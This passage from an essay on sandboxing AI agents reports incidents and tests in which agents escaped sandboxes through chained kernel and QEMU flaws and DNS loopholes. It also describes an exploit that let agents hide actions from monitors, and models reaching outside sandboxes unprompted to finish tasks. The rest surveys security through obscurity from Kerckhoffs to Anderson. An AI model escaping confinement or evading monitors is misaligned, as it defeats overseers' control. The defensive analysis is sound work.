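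1. After about an hour, the agent tried an exploit that it had written for a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel. The exploit crashed the host before the agent could read the flag.
2. The researcher updated the kernel. The agent then escaped by combining two flaws in a library that gives virtual machines network access. The library's developers had fixed both, but the researcher's version of Linux didn't have the fixes.
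3. The researcher installed the newest QEMU and networking library, and left out every QEMU feature that the machine didn't need. The agent escaped again, this time with a chain of three zero-days and one flaw whose fix had not reached the researcher's version of Linux. The flaws were in QEMU, the networking library and KVM.

The researcher counts three escapes, but the agent completed only two. In the other attempt it crashed the machine, though the researcher has no doubt that it would have succeeded with some more work. The agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch with little guidance, and gave up on several approaches that weren't working.

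The researcher also ran the agent against Firecracker, the minimal monitor from AWS. The agent didn't escape, but it locked up the host through flaws in the Linux kernel, all of which developers had already fixed in the newest source. A lock-up gives an attacker no access to anyone's data, but on a shared server it would stop every other customer's programs.

One escape is enough to refute the claim that an ordinary virtual machine will reliably contain a capable agent, but one failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a sandbox is secure, as Anderson explained about hired attackers in 1972. The researcher claims only that Firecracker is a much harder target, not that it is safe, and thinks the agent might have escaped with more time.

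The set-up also helped the agent. The agent ran outside the virtual machine and connected into it, so that crashes wouldn't end the test. This probably made it easier to learn about the host than it would be from inside. The researcher restarted the host whenever it froze, whereas in real use a freeze might have ended the attempt. The host also ran an old version of Linux with some processor protections turned off, although the agent couldn't develop a reliable attack that used the missing protections.

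The test is therefore strong evidence that an agent can find new flaws in this software and combine them into a working escape, but weaker evidence that an agent confined inside the machine could do so unnoticed.

### OpenAI's September incident and the tests that followed

According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the internet restrictions in September through a DNS loophole. Monitoring flagged the breach, but an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

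OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the pause, during which OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research environment. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source components and mistakes in the configuration of OpenAI's services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across boundaries that should have kept them apart.

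OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports escapes from hardened virtual machines. The machines may well have been microVMs, since OpenAI had moved this kind of work to them in July. If so, Firecracker's result in August is less reassuring about microVMs in general.

OpenAI says it fixed the problems and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take effort to exploit, or easy routes where the monitors would detect the agents' activity.

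The monitors have had weaknesses too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified the fixes. Since July, OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents.

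### Do agents leave when nobody asks them to?

The agent was instructed to escape in both SandboxEscapeBench and the Trail of Bits test, so they measured its ability to do so. The danger in everyday use also depends on whether an agent would try to escape while working on another task.

OpenAI's agents had no instructions to leave their sandbox, but they had tasks they couldn't complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more tokens for reasoning were also more likely to take part. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles by unintended means, and that this behaviour had increased during one of the relevant training runs.

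In May, Anthropic reported that Claude models sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete a task, apparently in an attempt to be helpful. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) then studied this behaviour for Anthropic in an experiment published in November, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something outside that would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Once outside, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models had.

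Simple measures, such as explaining the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, according to O'Rahilly and Kaviani. OpenAI similarly found in preliminary experiments that agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they took ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of a released product.

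Such measures take little effort and are worth using, but they don't replace a boundary. A 96% reduction from a rate of one third would still leave about one case in 75. The Siren scenarios were deliberately tempting, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower, but a company that runs millions of tasks would see some attempts. These measures also depend on the model's cooperation, which a successful prompt injection could remove. The experiment gives no evidence about whether a sound sandbox would contain the model, since every sandbox in it had a way out.

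### Flaws and misconfigurations

The table separates cases in which software failed to enforce a limit from cases in which someone had set the limit wrongly.

| Case | What gave way | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 8–13 July | Shared package service | Previously unknown flaws in a service that agents were allowed to use |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Kernel beneath a container | Recently disclosed flaw |
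| Anthropic's tests | Network routing | Misconfiguration |
| Trail of Bits | Host kernel, QEMU and a networking library | Known and unknown flaws |
| OpenAI, September | DNS restrictions | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI's own tests, disclosed in October | Virtual machines, open-source components and internal services | Unknown flaws and misconfigurations |

Misconfigurations and unknown flaws need different remedies. A misconfiguration is usually easy to fix, and defenders can look for it by regularly trying the connections that the sandbox should block. An unknown flaw is harder to handle because no setting is wrong and an ordinary check will pass. The main defences against it are exposing less code to the agent and adding independent barriers.

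OpenAI's package service needed both remedies. Flaws in the software let the agents out, but connecting so many of them to one complicated service with internet access made those flaws much more dangerous. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of sharing in their principle of least common mechanism.

An agent trying to escape a sandbox can use any kind of failure it finds. In SandboxEscapeBench, some models ignored the weakness they were supposed to exploit and used an easier one, logging in with default login details.

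### Were these sandboxes just badly built?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, addresses the question these cases raise in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments about AI safety. He points out that the problem isn't confined to one company, since Anthropic had similar incidents and Google's Gemini attacked some websites. Agents were also still escaping in late September, two months after OpenAI began strengthening its defences.

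An obvious reply is that these sandboxes failed because people built and ran them badly, and Green's own account of OpenAI's response strongly supports it. A team saw an agent using the message board in May and did nothing. After the crash in July, staff rebuilt the service without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Green says the security team acted only after the crash. This is slightly too harsh, because staff investigated the June alert, but they let the run continue, so the practical result was the same.

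The same reply applies to the other incidents. Better routing would have prevented the three incidents at Anthropic, and a correct DNS configuration would have prevented the September incident. Even the Trail of Bits researcher started with an outdated system.

It doesn't fit the later tests so well. In the third round at Trail of Bits, the agent escaped from a reduced build of the newest QEMU, a more careful set-up than most developers use. OpenAI's agents escaped from its research sandboxes in September, after a very public failure had given the company strong reason to secure them. If OpenAI still had exploitable gaps then, most organisations that run agents probably have some too.

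On the other hand, OpenAI was deliberately searching for weaknesses, using a lot of computing power, and could fix what its agents found, which is how a sandbox should improve. The tests don't show that every sandbox must fail, though flaws may remain after the fixes.

The reply is therefore right about most of the real incidents so far, but those incidents don't show that a carefully built sandbox is enough protection on its own against a highly capable agent. Trail of Bits recommends a minimal monitor such as Firecracker, with few privileges, active monitoring, a time limit on each agent and a fresh environment for each use.

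How far a developer can follow this advice depends on the task. `analyse.py` only has to average some sales figures, so it can run in a microVM that has no network and is deleted afterwards. An agent that installs packages and publishes code needs some outside connection, and OpenAI's agents escaped through the package service that was there to provide it.

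## What does it mean not to rely on secrecy?

Security engineers have long warned against relying on secrecy, as a company may do if it responds to sandbox failures by publishing less about how its sandboxes work. They usually shorten the warning to a phrase such as "no security through obscurity", which is ambiguous. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Secure by Default*, for example, says that "security through obscurity should be avoided" and doesn't elaborate. A reader could take this to mean that a sandbox must work even against attackers who understand it, that its developers should publish the design, or that hiding anything is pointless. The people who first stated the principle didn't make all three claims.

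### Kerckhoffs and the captured code book

The principle comes from military cryptography. A cipher is a method of scrambling messages, and its key is the secret value that determines how it scrambles a particular message. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that French army commanders could use by telegraph. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble.

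He used "secrecy" to mean hiding the material part of the system, such as tables, code books and devices, and explicitly excluded the key. He opposed relying on this secrecy because an army's commanders, unlike a few people who exchange letters for a short time, can't change their arrangements whenever they like. If many officers carry the code book, the army may lose it in any battle one of them fights, even if every officer is loyal. An army can therefore trust a system that needs secrecy only to its top commanders.

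Kerckhoffs rejected the French army's code book because it depended on secrecy. He rejected an Austrian colonel's improved grille, a plate with holes through which the sender writes the letters of a message, for the same reason, although he admired the work behind it. Such secrets had been stolen before. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French general Suchet's cipher and used it to help his side retake two towns.

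The third requirement is that users can remember the key without notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget the requirement to be able to change it. An army that can change its key can recover from a leak without replacing the whole system. Kerckhoffs considered this ability essential but warned against counting on it during the upheavals of a long campaign.

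Kerckhoffs also argued separately for openness. He wrote that the war ministry should accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. Officers who had studied ciphers and how to break them would avoid the blunders that give away a key. This goes beyond the second requirement, which an army could meet with an unpublished system.

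### Shannon's well-informed enemy

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, made the same idea an assumption of a mathematical theory. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), describes a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key. The sender chooses key number $i$ and turns the message $M$ into the scrambled text $E$:

$$E = T_i M$$

Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". Under this assumption, the enemy knows every transformation the system can apply to a message and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose.

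Real codebreakers often don't know what type of cipher they are facing, but Shannon argued that this uncertainty can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker has narrowed the cipher down to three types, the type is a part of the key with three possible values. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), or about 88 bits. Hiding which of three ciphers is in use, if each has that many keys, adds less than 1.6 bits.

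This reply doesn't cover an entirely new kind of cipher, which wouldn't be on the codebreaker's list. For that case, Shannon argued that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe. He also thought it realistic in the long run, because designers should expect an enemy to find out how their system works.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy is possible even when the enemy knows the system, but only if there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages. This corrected Kerckhoffs, who had conceded that a system that meets his second requirement could be unbreakable only in practice, not mathematically. But no officer could memorise a key as long as perfect secrecy requires, so Kerckhoffs was still right about any cipher that also meets his third requirement.

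### Open design on shared computers

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to computers in 1975. They were concerned with shared computers, where one user might write a program to get at another user's information. That situation is much closer to sandboxing than an intercepted telegram is.

Saltzer and Schroeder's paragraph on open design makes two claims. The first is "The design should not be secret." The second is that a mechanism should depend on the possession of specific keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, and not on attackers' ignorance. One of their reasons, that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret, is a reason to build systems that work even after attackers understand them. The other two reasons are benefits of letting people see the design, since reviewers can examine it safely and sceptical users can check it for themselves.

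They knew that someone could accept one of the two claims and reject the other. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the original page, with its footnote, in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university course. According to the footnote, people used to military security generally agreed that a mechanism shouldn't depend on ignorance, but some still wanted to keep its design secret, arguing that secrecy makes a break-in more expensive and, above all, more likely to be detected.

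The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on Saltzer and Schroeder for its own version. NIST's *Guide to General Server Security*, which dates from 2008 and has no later revision on record, states, "System security should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components." The guide doesn't tell anyone to publish a design. Taken literally, "components" could include passwords, but the guide evidently makes an exception for passwords and cryptographic keys, since it tells administrators to restrict access to password files and keys.

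### Three separate claims

The slogan about obscurity can therefore stand for any of these claims:

- A mechanism should still work after attackers learn how it works.
- Its developers should publish it.
- Keeping it secret has no value.

Suppose a company runs `analyse.py` in a container whose file tree leaves out the user's home directory. Someone who has read the container's whole configuration still can't write a script that opens the SSH key in that directory unless they also find a flaw. The company can keep the configuration private and still not rely on secrecy, because the container would protect the key even if an attacker knew the configuration. Similarly, Shannon's results assumed an enemy who knew the system, but they first appeared in a confidential report.

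To conclude that the company should publish, we would need another premise, such as that outsiders would find and report flaws its own staff had missed. Publishing a mechanism also doesn't make it work against people who know its design, since a filter with a gap still has that gap after publication.

Secrecy can still slightly benefit a system that would be secure without it. NIST's guide advises administrators to stop internet-facing servers from announcing their software and version, to delete the manufacturer's manuals, and to consider unusual names for folders. NIST says that hiding the version won't stop a skilled attacker from identifying the software, and that unusual names won't stop a determined one. But many attack tools check only the default locations, and an intruder who tries the usual names and fails loses time and may leave traces.

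Hiding a sandbox's design may delay the discovery of a flaw its developers missed, even if they built it to survive disclosure. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, which draws lessons from computer security for openness in AI, write that disclosure would make no difference to a perfectly secure system. But nobody knows how to build such a system, so developers can't be sure that their sandbox would survive disclosure.

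Security through obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a mechanism works. Hall and colleagues note that the phrase sometimes refers only to making obscurity the main protection instead of one measure among many. In that sense, giving a folder an unusual name is security through obscurity only if the administrator relies on the name and leaves the folder open to anyone who finds it.

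### From ciphers to sandboxes

Kerckhoffs's requirement originally covered only secret communication, as the longer version of the paper by Hall and colleagues notes, and people later extended it to security in general. Sandboxes are an awkward case because most of them have no key. (The SSH key in the running example is something the sandbox protects. It isn't part of how the sandbox works.)

A cipher has to let the intended reader read a message and stop a codebreaker, although both may know the method and have the same scrambled text, and only the intended reader has the key. Shannon observed that a cipher with only one possible key provides no secrecy, because the codebreaker then has the same information as the intended reader.

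A sandbox can provide security without a secret key, even when its design is fully published. A cipher needs a key because a codebreaker already has the scrambled message and can work on it without anyone's permission. `analyse.py` doesn't have the SSH key, even in encrypted form. It has to request the file from the kernel, which denies the request because no rule allows it, and no password would change that result. The protection depends on complete rules and on a kernel that applies them correctly to every request.

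Developers can therefore publish a sandbox's entire design without revealing a secret it needs. But they also lose two advantages of having a key.

A designer can calculate how hard a key is to guess. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker who tried a trillion of them per second would need about five billion billion years on average, assuming the cipher has no flaw that offers a shortcut. Nobody can calculate how much work it takes to find an unknown flaw in a hypervisor. Before the Trail of Bits test, no formula could have predicted how long the agent would need to escape from the newest version of QEMU.

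The other advantage is easier recovery. If an attacker learns a key, its users can choose a new one and keep the cipher, but when an attacker learns of a kernel flaw, someone has to write a fix and install it on every affected machine. That takes time, and the agent in the Trail of Bits test benefited from such delays.

A zero-day is a little like a key, since only those who know about it can use it to get in. But the defender didn't choose it, doesn't know about it and can't change it.

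Sandboxes do use some secrets, mostly where they let something through. One is the session token that Cowork's inner proxy checks. Anthropic has been able to describe that check publicly because the token, like a cryptographic key, is the part that must stay secret. The credentials that an outside proxy adds to requests work the same way. Operating systems also use secret random values to make memory errors harder to exploit.

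Some permissions don't depend on a secret. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. Linux treats an open file similarly. When gVisor's Gofer opens a folder and passes it to the Sentry, the Sentry refers to the folder by a small number. Another process can't use that number to reach the folder, because the kernel keeps a separate list of open files for each process. By contrast, a session token is a string of characters that usually works for anyone who has a copy, so its users have to keep it secret.

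The rest of the sandbox has no equivalent of the key, because no secret value can make up for an error in the kernel's system-call code, an emulated disk or an allowlist.

### Two tests for a hidden detail

Teaching summaries of open design usually make an exception for keys. The UC Davis summary allows a mechanism to rely on attackers not knowing specific information, such as passwords and cipher keys. UT Dallas' *Design Principles* explains the exception by saying that these are data, not algorithms. That distinction is too loose for a sandbox, because a service's network address is also data, but hiding it is a poor substitute for requiring a login.

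Two questions work better:

1. Would disclosing this detail be enough, by itself, to enable an escape?
2. Could the defender replace the detail quickly, without redesigning anything?

For any detail of a sandbox, the defender can ask whether disclosing it would be enough to enable an escape, and whether it can be replaced quickly. These questions correspond to Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements. If disclosure alone wouldn't enable an escape, the sandbox doesn't rely on hiding the detail, and the defender may hide it or not. If it would, but the defender can quickly replace the detail, the detail works like a key, and the defender should keep it secret and change it after a leak. If it would and the detail is hard to replace, the sandbox relies on obscurity and needs a real barrier.

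| Hidden detail | Is disclosure alone enough? | Is it quick to replace? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a system-call filter | No, unless the filter has a serious gap | Only partly, because programs need most of the permitted calls |
| Address of a service with no login | Yes, if the sandbox can reach it | No |
| Session token | Yes, for whatever the token permits | Yes |
| Random memory layout | No, the attacker also needs a flaw | Yes for a program, but the kernel needs a restart |

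Suppose the developers publish the seccomp filter that confines `analyse.py`. An attacker now knows exactly which system calls the script can make, but the kernel still blocks the others. The attacker could have learned much of this by having the script try calls and seeing which ones failed, although a filter that kills the process after a forbidden call would make this slower and easier to notice. Publication saves the attacker that effort and shows which parts of the kernel are worth searching for flaws, but the attacker still has to find one.

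The answer changes if the developers forgot to block a call that is enough on its own for an escape. Publishing the filter would then reveal the way out, and secrecy would have been the only protection. The developers should close the gap, but they may not know it exists, so the first test is only as reliable as their knowledge of the mechanism.

The service with no login is a clearer case. Imagine a company that keeps its sales database on an internal network, with no password, at an address that no document mentions. If the sandbox can reach that network, `analyse.py` needs only the address to connect, and it may be able to find the address by scanning the network. A small network with 254 machine addresses and 65,535 TCP ports on each has about 16.6 million combinations. At 10,000 attempts per second, a program could try them all in less than half an hour. Moving the database would mean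 updating every program that uses it, and the new address would be just as easy to find. The company should require a credential or block the sandbox's access to the network.

A web address that contains 128 random bits works as a token, because nobody could guess it and its owner could cancel it and issue another. It is still riskier than an ordinary token, because people and software often copy web addresses into messages and logs without treating them as secrets.

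Session tokens are meant to be secret. If `analyse.py` obtained the token of another user's session, it could do whatever that token permits until the token expired or someone cancelled it. But the service can issue a new token in seconds without changing anything else. Kerckhoffs worried about getting new keys to an army on campaign. Software has largely removed that problem, although somebody still has to notice the leak. A shared secret is harder to replace. For example, cancelling the shared login for OpenAI's package service would presumably have interrupted every run that used it.

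The last case, a random memory layout, makes memory errors harder to exploit. An attacker often has to know where particular code or data is in memory, so operating systems put these in unpredictable places each time a program starts. The method is public and only the positions are secret, as with a cipher and its key. Knowing the positions helps a script escape its sandbox only if it also has a memory error to exploit. If it does, knowing them may determine whether the exploit works or just crashes the program.

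A program gets a new layout when it restarts, so a leak is usually useful only for a short time. The kernel keeps its layout until the whole machine restarts, so one leak could help every hostile program that shares the kernel until then.

Two details can each pass the first test but fail it when an attacker learns both. For example, the address of a password-protected service is harmless on its own, and so is the password if the attacker doesn't know where to use it. One configuration file may contain both, so a defender should apply the test to everything an attacker could learn at the same time.

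## Is an open mechanism safer than a hidden one?

The case for openness rests on four premises:

- Details of a mechanism eventually get out.
- A leaked mechanism costs more to replace than a leaked key.
- Outsiders who inspect a mechanism find faults that its developers missed.
- People who bear the risk can check an open mechanism for themselves.

Secrets can leak and be hard to replace, which are reasons not to rely on secrecy. The case for publishing the mechanism depends on outsiders inspecting it and users checking it.

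### Can a design stay hidden?

Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, once advised virologists on whether to publish dangerous research. His first point was that security based on secrecy is "inherently fragile".

The MIFARE Classic, a contactless chip card that Philips launched in 1994, is a well-known example. London's Oyster card and many office doors used it. Philips kept secret both the card's cipher and the exchange in which card and reader prove to each other that they know the key. In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had worked out most of the cipher by polishing away a chip's layers and photographing its circuits. In 2008, a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands reconstructed the whole mechanism and found serious weaknesses that let them recover a key from a genuine reader in less than a second. NXP, which had split off from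 Philips and now sold the card, asked a Dutch court to stop the group from publishing, and the court refused.

The secret had lasted about 13 years, and NXP and Philips had sold more than a billion cards. A defender could fairly call that a success, since a secret only has to outlast the product it protects. We also hear about secret designs mostly when they fail, so a list of famous failures doesn't show what share of secrets leak. The US National Security Agency has kept some of its ciphers classified for decades.

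But Philips could not have known in advance that the secret would last 13 years, or been sure afterwards that it had, because a criminal who worked out the cipher in 2000 would have had good reason to keep quiet. The agency also controls who can handle its equipment, whereas anyone could buy a MIFARE card and take it apart. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force study), writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that people can often reverse-engineer hardware with surprisingly little effort.

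A sandbox that a company ships to customers' laptops is like the card, because an attacker can study a copy for as long as they like. A sandbox that runs only on the company's own servers is easier to hide, although the programs inside it can still probe it. The premise is therefore strong for anything a company distributes and weaker for what it keeps on its own servers.

### What replacement costs

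Film studios and electronics companies protected DVDs with the Content Scramble System, which reached the market in 1996. They gave its details only to companies that agreed to keep them confidential. Each disc carried many encrypted copies of its own key, one for each player key. If someone extracted a player key, the licensing body could leave the copy for that key off future discs.

In October 1999, programmers released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. They had learned the decryption method and one player's key from playback software. Retiring that key would have achieved little, because the cipher was so weak that others soon worked out many of the remaining player keys. Existing players could not have played new discs that used a different cipher. The industry therefore left the broken system on DVDs and introduced a different one, AACS, with the next generation of discs in 2006.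 AACS uses a published cipher, and its designers also published the specification.

Openness didn't stop people from extracting AACS keys. A player has to contain a key, and the player's owner may be the attacker, so no design could have kept the key entirely safe. Hall and colleagues note that obscurity is still common in this kind of copy protection. But the AACS licensing body could retire a leaked key and keep using the same system, which is the kind of recovery Kerckhoffs wanted for an army.

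Replacing MIFARE was also slow. Transport for London began issuing Oyster cards with a different chip that used published ciphers around the end of 2009, two years after the first announcement, and the old cards stayed in use after that.

Software is easier to replace than discs and cards, so the premise is weaker for a sandbox. A company that runs one on its own servers may be able to replace it in days. But a rushed replacement can keep the old design's faults, a risk that doesn't arise when a key is replaced with a new random one. After OpenAI hurriedly rebuilt a package service in July 2026, agents escaped through it again within two days.

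### Do outsiders find what insiders miss?

Banks use cryptographic processors to protect the PINs that customers type into cash machines. According to Ross Anderson, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to these processors for some 20 years, until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The industry's insiders had evidently missed a whole family of faults.

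However, some of the manuals had been available online. Outsiders could have looked earlier and didn't, so a design can be public and still go unexamined. Hall and colleagues report Schneier's view that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly.

Heartbleed is the standard example of a flaw that nobody noticed in public code. OpenSSL is an open-source library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A version released in March 2012 left out a check on the length of a message, so anyone on the internet could read pieces of a server's memory, possibly including its private key. A Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and the public learned of it in April 2014. By then it affected roughly half a million websites. OpenSSL had very few developers and received only about $2,000 a year in donations,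 although much of the internet depended on it.

Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years, but apparently nobody reported the flaw. Publishing code therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will inspect it. A closed library wouldn't necessarily have been safer, because a company's programmers could have made the same mistake and fewer people could have found it. The incident also complicates the claim that keys are easy to replace. Website operators had to install a fix and then replace keys that might have leaked, and many who fixed the software kept their old keys for weeks.

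The backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, gained the maintainer's trust and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing the backdoor, which let its creator secretly run commands on some machines that accept SSH logins.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the new release. He could find the cause as an outsider because the software was open, whereas a customer of a closed product might only have been able to report slow logins.

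On the other hand, openness had let an unidentified stranger into the project. A company can hire a malicious programmer too, but it normally knows the person's name. Reading the code in the public repository would not have been enough, because a part that activated the backdoor appeared only in the packaged release. Freund wasn't auditing the library when he found the backdoor, and without the half-second delay it might have spread to a great many servers.

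The cases support a limited version of the premise. Outsiders find serious faults that insiders missed, but they may take years, and they tend to find faults where someone has a reason to look.

### Comparisons of open and closed software

Individual cases can't show whether open or closed software is safer on average. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared 17 open and closed packages using published vulnerability reports and patch records. He found no clear advantage for either kind. How well developers fixed flaws depended more on the policy of the project or company than on whether the source was open.

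Seventeen packages is a small sample, and programs differ in age, purpose and number of users. A high count of published flaws is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the code is bad or that people are inspecting it well.

Schryen also cites a study of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, in which flaws from the original code had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. He thinks this seems to refute the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and it does refute a literal reading. But the figure covers only one open system, so it doesn't show whether flaws survive longer in closed ones.

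Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied the narrower question of whether attackers exploit a known flaw more when they can read the source code. According to HITB's *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010), he matched 400 million intrusion detection alerts, collected over two years, with details of the software and flaws involved. LinuxInsider quotes his finding that attackers exploited open-source flaws sooner, more widely and more often than closed-source ones.

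The sample is very large, but the alerts record attempted attacks, many of which fail. The comparison also leaves out flaws that were removed before release. Ransbotham, in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, accepts that public source code may help reviewers find flaws before release, but argues that the advantage can reverse afterwards, because attackers can use the source to learn how a known weakness works. Open code could therefore contain fewer flaws but attract more attacks per flaw.

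*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that were publicly disclosed in full with attacks on flaws that went through a more limited form of disclosure. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more targets. This is good evidence for telling the developer first, but it has little bearing on whether to publish a mechanism, because describing a seccomp filter is different from announcing a flaw in it.

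A newer study, *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), is much larger than Schryen's, with 31,267 vulnerability reports on 14,675 packages in ten programming languages. It covers only open-source packages, so it can't establish how they compare with closed software.

### Can the people at risk check for themselves?

Saltzer and Schroeder thought that an open design would let sceptical users convince themselves that a system was adequate. One objection is that almost nobody can do this. For example, a developer who wants monthly sales averages won't read gVisor's source code.

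Hall and colleagues answer that users benefit anyway, through what they call public trust mechanisms. In other fields these include certification, regulation and professional standards. In security, a small number of experts examine widely used designs and everyone else relies on the result. For example, NIST chooses new ciphers in public competitions and requires entrants to publish full descriptions so that anyone can attack the ciphers. Hall and colleagues say this kind of testing has become essential even for ciphers used in otherwise secret products.

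A company could instead show its design to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, which gives customers some assurance without telling attackers anything. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and Ross Anderson warns that such evaluators often do much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders do once the product is on sale. If the auditor finds nothing, customers can't check that conclusion. Some companies reduce this problem by committing in advance to publish the auditor's report.

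The published design may not be the one that is running. In the xz case, the packaged release differed from the public code. Customers of a hosted sandbox have even less ability to check, because the software runs on someone else's machine.

Still, some useful checks require no expertise in code. For example, Anthropic documents that Claude Code's sandbox allows broad read access by default, so users can know to block access to the folder that holds their SSH keys. If Anthropic had kept the default secret, attackers could have discovered it by trying to read a file, while many users would have assumed that the sandbox protected their keys.

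### Ross Anderson's model

Publishing code can help both people who want to fix its flaws and people who want to exploit them. Ross Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) argues that these two effects cancel exactly under certain ideal assumptions.

He began with reliability growth theory, which describes how software improves as testers find and remove bugs. Each bug has a rate $\varepsilon$, the chance that one random test triggers it. After $t$ tests, the chance that nobody has found a given bug is $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. Testers soon find the bugs that are easy to trigger, so the remaining ones are hard to trigger.

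If $\rho(\varepsilon)$ describes how many bugs the program had at each rate to begin with, the chance that the next test hits one of those remaining is approximately

$$E(t) = \int \varepsilon \, \rho(\varepsilon) \, e^{-\varepsilon t} \, d\varepsilon$$

Anderson and two colleagues had earlier argued that in a large program the bugs follow roughly $\rho(\varepsilon) = K/\varepsilon$, with rare bugs much more numerous than common ones. The two $\varepsilon$ terms then cancel, and the integral gives

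$$E(t) \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

$K$ is lower when the original code is better. Ten times as much testing makes a failure ten times less likely. This is slow progress, because a program needs about 10,000 hours of testing before we can expect it to run that long without a failure.

Now suppose the developers hide the source code, which makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find. Each rate $\varepsilon$ falls to $\varepsilon/\lambda$, so

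$$E(t) \approx \int \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{K}{\varepsilon} \, e^{-\varepsilon t/\lambda} \, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{K\lambda}{t} = \frac{K}{t}$$

The $\lambda$ cancels out because hiding the source hinders defenders as much as attackers. With $\lambda = 5$, any particular flaw is five times as hard for either side to find, so the defenders' 10,000 tests did only as much good as 2,000 tests with the source and left more flaws for attackers to find.

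This depends on the defenders, like the attackers, having tested without the source. If the defenders did all their testing with the source and only the attackers lack it, the attacker's chance falls to $K/\lambda t$, and hiding the code is a real advantage. Anderson replies that insiders do only a small part of the testing of a big commercial product. Fifty insiders who are each a hundred times as effective as an outsider do as much as 5,000 outside testers, and a popular product may have tens of thousands of outside testers.

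The result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent of one another, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson never claimed that all these assumptions hold in practice. He compared his theorem to a result in economics which states that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount of money. Real auctions differ enormously, but economists can use the auction result to identify which conditions to examine.

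He went on to list more than a dozen ways in which real systems break the symmetry. Several matter for sandboxes:

- **Slow fixes.** The model removes a bug the moment someone finds it. In reality, IBM fixed mainframe bugs, on average, the eighth time that customers reported them, and customers often delay installing a fix in case it breaks something. Attackers benefit from every delay.
- **Related bugs.** One discovery may reveal a whole family of flaws, as it did with the PIN processors. A design that few people have examined can then fail all at once.
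- **Code quality.** Programmers may write more carefully if they expect strangers to read their work, which would give open systems a lower $K$. Commercial deadlines can have the opposite effect.
- **Vendors' incentives.** Anderson's team found that companies often kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. One company spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame.
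- **Hostile testers.** People who want to break something look harder. When the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who had lost legal access put great effort into breaking the encryption.

Another imbalance favours attackers whether the design is open or closed. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's is about one in a thousand. Inspection by outsiders helps little in such a system and works better on one small enough to have few bugs, which is another argument for Saltzer and Schroeder's economy of mechanism.

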